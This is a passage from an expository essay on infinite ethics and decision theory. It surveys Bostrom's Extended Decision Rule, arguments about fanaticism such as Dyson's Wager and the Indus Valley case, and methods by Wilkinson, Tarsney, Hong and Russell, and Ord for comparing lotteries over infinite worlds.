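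There may be a way to repair step two. One method, Relative Expectation Theory, compares two options by matching their outcomes in order, worst with worst, best with best, and so on, then averaging the differences. If saving a child adds the same amount of value to every possible future, the average difference is positive and the method ranks saving the child higher. But it can't compare options when an act changes the probability that humanity survives to play the Aquila game at all. Wilkinson argues that a stronger method, Invariant Value Theory, can handle these cases too. A defender of EDR could adopt it, but this would make the simpler half of the rule much more complicated.

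### From infinite stakes to finite ones

Philosophers now mostly use "fanaticism" for the claim that, for any finite good and any positive probability, there is some larger finite good for which a chance of that size is better than the smaller good for certain. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, distinguishes this from Bostrom's sense, which concerns infinite goods. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, traces the word to Bostrom's paper and to a 2013 dissertation by Nicholas Beckstead.

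EDR is fanatical in both senses. Step two uses expected value with no upper limit, so a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of saving twenty quadrillion people beats saving one person for certain. Dropping step one would remove only the fanaticism about infinite stakes.

Wilkinson begins with a choice called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would research computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research would eventually allow infinitely many blissful lives if it received this donation, but not otherwise. Even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. It is also the better choice under EDR if nothing offsets its effect on the chance of infinite good.

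Wilkinson finds this verdict counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. The argument he considers most compelling concerns the Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose fanaticism about finite stakes is false. Then some sure benefit is at least as good as some fixed, tiny chance of a larger benefit, however large that benefit is. The total value of the world includes whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley. The donor cannot affect those events and is very uncertain how good or bad they were.

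The sure benefit can raise the world's total value to a given level only if the rest of the world's value falls just short of that level. The long shot, if it succeeds, can do so even if the rest falls short by an enormous amount. If the uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough, a long shot with a big enough prize gives the world a better chance of reaching any given level. The long shot is then the better choice according to Stochastic Dominance, a principle few decision theorists dispute.

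But suppose the donor could spend years on research and learn exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. Past events that are the same whichever option the donor chooses should not affect the choice. With the uncertainty gone, the long shot would no longer be better, whatever the donor discovered. An opponent of fanaticism must therefore prefer the long shot now while knowing that any possible discovery would remove that preference. Wilkinson thinks it more reasonable to accept fanaticism.

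If Wilkinson is right about finite stakes, the verdict on Dyson's Wager follows. Some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot better than saving one life, and replacing that prize with infinitely many blissful lives only improves the gamble. The argument gives less support to EDR as a whole, because it assumes that the value of the background events is finite. A canonically infinite world has no total value, so there are no levels of total value to reach.

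### A contradiction on the fanatic's side

Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the premises of the Indus Valley argument contradict each other. The argument relies on a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would not be better than another whatever you learned, it is not better now. Together with Stochastic Dominance, this principle implies that fanaticism is false.

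The proof uses gambles like the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. If fanaticism is true, the prizes can be made to grow so fast that the gamble is better than any prize it could pay. If two such gambles are independent and the second has slightly better prizes, then the second is better by Stochastic Dominance. But whatever the second gamble turns out to pay, that finite prize is worse than the first gamble, whose outcome is still unknown. So the fanatic prefers the second gamble, but learning its outcome would remove that preference whatever the outcome was. The opponent of fanaticism has the same problem in the Indus Valley case.

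Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false, and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the available positions. A weaker principle, which applies when there are only finitely many things one might learn, is compatible with fanaticism. With some further assumptions, it even implies fanaticism about either gains or losses.

The contradiction threatens step two of EDR more than step one, since it comes from finite prizes with no upper limit. Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that related arguments by Russell and Yoaav Isaacs require a limit on value within each level of a lexical ranking, but still allow one level to outrank another. Someone persuaded by these arguments could cap the finite values in step two and still sacrifice a million species at step one.

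### Rescues and the price of refusing

Kowalczyk defends fanaticism about finite rescues in a different way. A boat captain can either save one person on a small island for certain or head for a large island with four people, which the boat has a 1/3 chance of reaching. The captain does not know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives everyone a 1/5 chance of survival, while heading for the large one gives everyone 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15. The large island is the better choice because it gives everyone a better chance. Learning who is where should not change that, because it does not matter which people are saved. The same reasoning works for any positive probability of reaching the large island, if enough people are there.

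This argument does not extend easily to infinite stakes. Kowalczyk imagines an infinite row of people in danger. One plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other plan has the same probabilities of saving one, two, four or more people, but it starts from the second person and saves a separate group in each possible outcome. The first plan gives every person a better chance, yet both plans have the same chances of saving any given number of people. The principles that favoured the large island now conflict. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may have no single correct extension to such cases, but that all reasonable extensions rank finite rescues the same way. If so, one can accept fanaticism about finite rescues without accepting step one.

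Tarsney argues that consistently refusing long shots is harder than it looks. Most real long shots add a little to an existing chance of success rather than create a chance where there was none. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Bostrom's case has the same form, since the act adds one in ten quadrillion to whatever chance of infinite good already exists.

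Suppose an agent would always give up a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of infinite good to save a million species, whatever the chance was to begin with. Tarsney's reasoning shows that these preferences become circular if the agent also adds up value. The agent starts in a world certain to contain infinite good and only finite bad, then makes the trade ten quadrillion times. They approve of each trade and end up with an enormous number of species and no chance of infinite good. But anyone who adds up value must prefer the certain infinite good they started with.

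Tarsney derives the same kind of circle for finite stakes, assuming only that every outcome could be improved and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one. He does not recommend fanaticism, and suggests that people who find it counterintuitive should allow for incomplete preferences, in which an agent sometimes neither prefers one option to another nor regards them as equally good. Such an agent could decline to rank the million species against the tiny chance of infinite good. EDR does not allow this, because any difference in probability at step one settles the ranking.

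## Comparing infinite worlds that the rule treats as equal

At step one, the smallest difference in the chance of infinite good can decide a choice, but the rule ignores differences in value between infinitely good worlds. Suppose act A has a 0.99 chance of leading to a world in which infinitely many people each have a value of 2, and otherwise leads to a finite world worth 10. Act B has a 0.99 chance of leading to a world in which the same people each have a value of 1, and otherwise leads to a finite world worth 11. Neither act risks infinite bad, so both score 0.99 at step one. Step two compares 10 with 11, so an agent who follows EDR chooses B, giving up a 99 per cent chance of doubling the value of infinitely many lives for a 1 per cent chance of one extra unit of value.

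If the infinite worlds were certain, EDR would rank neither act above the other, because both would score 1 at step one and step two would have no finite worlds to average. Giving infinite outcomes priority over finite ones does not determine how infinite outcomes compare with each other.

Adding a stage that ranks infinite worlds before considering finite value would favour A. But because two infinite worlds can differ by very little, this stage would make a one-in-a-trillion chance of curing one headache in an infinite world outweigh saving a million people in a finite one. Bostrom has doubts about giving such distinctions strict priority over finite value, and suggests that a defender of EDR might hope they make no practical difference. But these distinctions do matter in practice if any of our actions changes how well infinitely many people live without changing the chance that those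 people exist.

### Adding up differences between worlds

One way to compare infinite worlds is to look only at where they differ. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) gives the example of choosing between rescuing one person and rescuing five others, in a world with infinitely many people who are safe either way.

| | Person 1 | Persons 2 to 6 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
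| Save five | 0 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Difference | −1 | +1 each | 0 |

Additivity compares two worlds that contain the same locations. We subtract the second world's value from the first's at each location and add up the results. The first world is at least as good as the second if the sum is zero or more, or grows to positive infinity, whatever the order of addition. For example, if we compare saving five people with saving one, both worlds have an infinite total, but the differences add up to −1 + 5 = 4, so saving five is better.

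Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne proved that three simpler principles imply Additivity for any transitive ranking. The first is Pareto, which holds that a world is better if it has more value at some locations and no less at any other. The second is that adding the same local values to two worlds never changes how they rank. The third is that worlds with finite totals rank by those totals. An aggregationist would find it hard to give up any of these principles.

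EDR can also favour saving the five, but only if the world might be finite. With Additivity, the benefit to the five is enough reason to save them even if the world is certainly infinite.

Additivity does not rank two worlds when each is better than the other at infinitely many locations. Bostrom imagines an immortal who could have daily well-being of 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, …, and their sum depends on the order in which they are added. If the days are added in sequence, the first life ranks higher because its running total is larger from the fourth day onward.

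People may lack the natural order that days have. Bostrom's example is a hotel with infinitely many rooms, whose guests have well-being 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … in one world and 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … in another. Compared room by room, the first world is better. But the guests could turn either pattern into the other by swapping rooms, without anyone becoming better or worse off. A utilitarian who thinks that only people's well-being matters must therefore either give room numbers moral weight or leave the two worlds unranked.

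### Averaging each location's prospects

A ranking of worlds is still not enough for choices under uncertainty, which also depend on how much better one world is than another. An agent may know that world X is better than Y and that Y is better than Z, and still not know whether to accept Y for certain or take a gamble that yields either X or Z.

One solution, which Wilkinson calls Local Expectations, is to calculate the expected value at each location, treat the results as a single world, and compare such worlds using Additivity. If nonexistent people count as 0, each of the infinitely many people in the opening example has an expected value of at least 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 under A. Under B, each has an expected value of 0.99, apart from any contribution from the finite world. A is therefore better by an infinite amount.

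Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham have defended versions of this method, and Bostrom describes another as part of a proposal separate from EDR. That proposal, which he doesn't endorse either, replaces ordinary totals with hyperreal numbers. A world's value is the sequence of its running totals. Infinitely many 1s give (1, 2, 3, 4, …), called ω, and infinitely many 2s give (2, 4, 6, 8, …), or 2ω. Raising the second person's value from 1 to 3 in the first world gives (1, 4, 5, 6, …). This equals ω + 2, or (3, 4, 5, 6, …), because the two sequences match everywhere after the first place.

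These totals can be multiplied by probabilities. Bostrom compares a sure world worth ω + 2 with a gamble that yields a world worth ω with probability p and one worth ω + 3 otherwise. The gamble is better if p is less than 1/3. All three worlds contain infinite good and no bad, so EDR cannot rank one option above the other.

Wilkinson objects to Local Expectations with a case called Egregious Energy. The objection therefore also applies to Bostrom's hyperreal proposal, but not to EDR. In this case, a new energy source would benefit a finite number of people, then harm everyone who came after them through pollution that fades but never disappears. The longer the energy source takes to get working, the more people benefit. The numbers below show how much better or worse each person's life would be than if nobody used the energy source, and the pattern continues forever.

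| Probability | Person 1 | Next 2 people | Next 4 people | Next 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 each | −1/4 each | −1/8 each |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 each | −1/4 each | −1/8 each |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 each | −1/8 each |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 each |
| Expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Every person's expected value is positive, so Local Expectations favours the energy source. But in every row, each group after the lucky one loses 1 unit in total. There are infinitely many such groups, so the losses are infinite while the gains are finite, and the energy source is certain to make the world worse.

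Some people may care more about improving everyone's prospects than about the guaranteed loss. Wilkinson replies that the point of a decision theory is to help us get what we care about, which for an aggregationist is a better world. Wilkinson also shows that the verdict of Local Expectations can reverse when we replace the original worlds with equally good ones. In the first row, the gain of 2 cancels the losses of the next six people, so Additivity implies that setting all seven values to 0 makes the world neither better nor worse. If we do the same in every row, nobody has a positive expected value any more, and Local Expectations implies that we should reject the energy source.

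EDR's verdict depends on what the zeros stand for. If the baseline is a world with no value, the energy source is certain to produce infinite bad and only finite good. It scores −1 at step one and the baseline scores 0, so EDR rejects the energy source. But Wilkinson notes that the zeros could represent very good lives. If everyone would otherwise have a life worth 10, every outcome contains infinite good and no bad. The two options then tie at step one, and step two can't break the tie because there are no finite worlds to compare.

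A slight chance of a finite future would break the tie the wrong way. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, there is a one-in-a-million chance that only the first seven people will ever exist. Their expected gains from the energy source add up to

1 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.75

Under EDR, the agent should then adopt the energy source, although they are almost certain that it will do infinite harm.

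### Averaging the differences between worlds

Wilkinson's alternative, Expectations of Differences 1 (ED1), reverses the order of calculation in Local Expectations. Local Expectations averages over outcomes at each location and then adds up the results across locations. ED1 first adds up, across locations, how much each possible world differs from some baseline world, then averages those totals by probability.

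Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of a world with values 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, … and a world with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …. The alternative is a sure world in which everyone has 1. Taking the second world as the baseline, the first is better by 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the sure world by 1 + 1 = 2. The gamble is therefore worth

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5

against 2 for the sure world, so the gamble is better. (Wilkinson's preprint misprints the 2.5 as 4½.) In Egregious Energy, every outcome is infinitely worse than the baseline, so ED1 rejects the energy source, however good the baseline lives are.

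Three principles together imply ED1. The first, Stochastic Dominance, favours better chances of reaching any given level of value, as in the Indus Valley argument. The second requires agreement with ordinary expected value whenever the expected totals are finite. The third is that adding the same local values to every world in both lotteries doesn't change how the lotteries rank.

ED1 still can't compare A with B, because their possible worlds differ by infinite amounts in a way that leaves no usable baseline. Wilkinson's second version, ED2, relies on a different way of writing expected value. For finite worlds arranged from worst to best, the difference in expected value between two lotteries is the sum, over all the worlds, of

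(difference in the chance of doing at least this well) × (improvement over the next world down)

ED2 applies this to infinite worlds, using rough bounds when an improvement has no exact size. In the opening example, A has a 0.99 chance of the better infinite world and B has none. The two acts are equally likely to lead to some infinite world. B is certain to do at least as well as the finite world worth 11, and A has only a 0.99 chance of doing so. We can safely underestimate the gap between the two infinite worlds by treating it as one unit, the same size as the gap between the finite worlds. A's advantage is then at least

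0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98

so A is better. This again counts people who do not exist as having a value of 0, since Wilkinson's rule applies only when all the worlds contain the same locations.

ED2 follows from Stochastic Dominance, the principle about adding the same values, Independence (which EDR violates), and one further assumption. The further assumption is that a gamble with probability p of a good world, and otherwise a world where every local value is zero, is exactly as good as the certainty of a world where every local value is p times what it is in the good world.

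A very small change in probability can leave ED2 unable to rank two options. Combined with Additivity, ED2 ranks an even chance of all 2s or all 0s above a sure world of 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If the chance of all 2s is even slightly below a half, it gives no ranking, because the gamble then has a slightly lower expected value at infinitely many locations and a much higher one at infinitely many others. Wilkinson points out that Local Expectations has the same problem, and attributes it to the weakness of Additivity. A stronger ranking of worlds could solve it if the locations have a suitable order.

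### Ignoring what we cannot predictably affect

Tarsney and Wilkinson look for a principle that the rival methods share. For each location and each level of value, they find how much the two options differ in the probability of that value occurring there, then multiply this difference by the value. If these products add up to the same sum in any order, the sum determines how the options rank. Every existing proposal for comparing lotteries over infinite worlds implies this principle when combined with the method of adding differences between worlds. The principle does not rank the options in Egregious Energy, where the proposals disagree.

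The principle lets an agent ignore every location whose prospects are the same under both options. Suppose three people nearby have a combined expected value of 3 under one act and 2 under another, while infinitely many distant people each have an even chance of 1 or 0 under either. The first act is better, even if the choice changes how the distant people's lives turn out, as long as it doesn't change their chances.

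Tarsney and Wilkinson think this describes many of our decisions. Current physics suggests that we can affect only finitely many lives before the universe runs out of usable energy. Random fluctuations may keep producing life after that, but we have no evidence about how our acts would affect it, so the probabilities of what happens then are the same whatever we do. We can then reason as if only the part of the world we predictably affect existed.

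EDR also compares options by their finite value, but it does so by supposing that the whole world is finite. In the *Research Council* case, EDR favours the Cambridge grant because it considers only the possibility that the world is finite. If each grant affects finitely many people, Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle considers both the finite and infinite possibilities and favours the Oxford grant, which has the higher average benefit. Their principle also condemns genocide even if there is no chance that the world is finite.

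The difficulty is that we might predictably affect infinitely many people. Reducing the risk of human extinction, as in Bostrom's naturalistic example, might raise the chance that our descendants create them. Some of these choices are easy. Raising the probability of an infinite, entirely happy population from 0.50 to 0.51 is an improvement under the shared principle. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that such improvements should outrank any finite consideration, so their approach doesn't remove fanaticism.

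Other choices have no clear answer, and the shared principle does not rank their options. For example, the new population might contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Our choice might determine which people exist, or it might affect the values of a future society, and so whether its members have well-being 2, 6, 2, 6, … or 3, 4, 3, 4, ….

Tarsney and Wilkinson are mainly interested in longtermism, the view that the value of what we do now depends mostly on its effects on the far future. They conclude that infinite effects would probably strengthen the case for longtermism if we could compare them. If we can't, the choices longtermists care about most may be the ones in which no option is better than another. They are hopeful that incomparability is not very widespread, but acknowledge that nobody has yet found the theory that would show this.

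### A conflict between people and outcomes

Egregious Energy depends on adding up values and taking expectations, but rejecting one of those methods is not enough to escape the conflict, which Hong and Russell (2024) show in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* to be much more general. In their *Two Teams* case, infinitely many people belong to a red team and a blue team. Each team consists of numbered groups, with 2 people in the first, 16 in the second, 512 in the third and 2 to the power n² in the nth.

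In the first game, a coin toss selects one team. Someone then tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, everyone in the nth group of the selected team gets a cake. In the second game, everyone in the nth group of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss n + 1. Each person in the nth group has the same chance of a cake in either game, 1/2^(n + 1).

| First heads | Cakes if one team wins | Cakes if both teams can win |
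|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Toss 3 | 512 | 32 |

The first game gives out more cake however the coins land, so it is better according to Statewise Dominance, the principle that an option certain to turn out better is better. But the games are equal according to Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that options equally good for everyone are equally good overall. EDR doesn't favour the first game either. Even if only the cakes have value, so that every outcome is finite, both games have an infinite expected number of cakes and tie at step two.

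None of this requires a numerical scale of well-being. Hong and Russell's general proof covers many theories that involve risk aversion, priority for the worst off or discounting of small probabilities. Besides the two principles, it needs only two weak assumptions about trade-offs. One is that some gain to other people can make up for any loss to finitely many people. The other is that, for an individual, an equal or greater chance of some good can make up for losing a chance of a different good.

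We have to reject at least one of these assumptions. Hong and Russell think that giving up Statewise Dominance changes the subject, because we rank uncertain options in order to get better outcomes. Without the assumption about individuals, a larger chance of a benefit may be worse for someone than a smaller chance of the same benefit. Without the assumption about trade-offs between people, either some people matter more than others or almost no sacrifice is ever worthwhile.

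Wilkinson's methods give up Ex Ante Pareto. One rationale is that only the overall pattern of well-being matters, not who has which life. On this view, a change can benefit everyone without improving the outcome. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level of well-being, positive and negative, and everyone moves up by one. Everyone is better off, but the pattern is unchanged. One can instead keep the principle that an outcome better for everyone is better overall, and reject it only for risks. Then it can sometimes be worse to reduce everyone's risk of harm.

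### Giving infinite worlds numerical totals

Ord, who suggested the hyperreal approach to Bostrom in 2004, developed it into a general theory of infinite sums in 2025. The new theory replaces the ordinary infinite sum with one that runs up to the hyperreal number ω. As in Bostrom's version, infinitely many 1s are worth ω and infinitely many 2s are worth 2ω, while changing the first 1 to a 0 lowers the total to ω − 1. The expected value of A in the opening example is then

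0.99 × 2ω + 0.01 × 10 = 1.98ω + 0.1

and the expected value of B is 0.99ω + 0.11. A is better by almost ω.

The method has trouble with sums whose running totals keep switching sign. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, positive at every odd place and negative at every even one. Deciding whether the sum is positive requires an ultrafilter, a rule for which infinite sets of places count as "large". If the odd places count as large, the total is ω/2 + 1/2, and if the even ones do, it is −ω/2. No finite description can single out one ultrafilter, and it is hard to see why any of them should settle a moral question.

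Ord therefore accepts a comparison as settled only if it holds on every ultrafilter. This ranks sequences the same way as an older method, the overtaking criterion, which prefers the sequence whose running total eventually becomes and stays higher. Ord's method also provides numbers, which an agent can combine with probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson explain that any explicitly stated rule must leave some pairs of infinite worlds unranked if it counts a gain for everyone as an improvement and treats swaps among finitely many people as neutral.

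Ord's method also has a problem with gambles. In the St. Petersburg game every possible prize is finite, but the method gives the game an infinite value. An agent should therefore be willing to trade a sure outcome of that same infinite value for a chance to play, knowing they will regret it whatever they win. Ord's best guess is that we must give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

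The method also needs a point from which to start adding. Time may have one, but physical space has no known centre. Ord sees no way to apply the method to an infinite set of people considered apart from their positions, which is how many utilitarians would describe what matters in the world.
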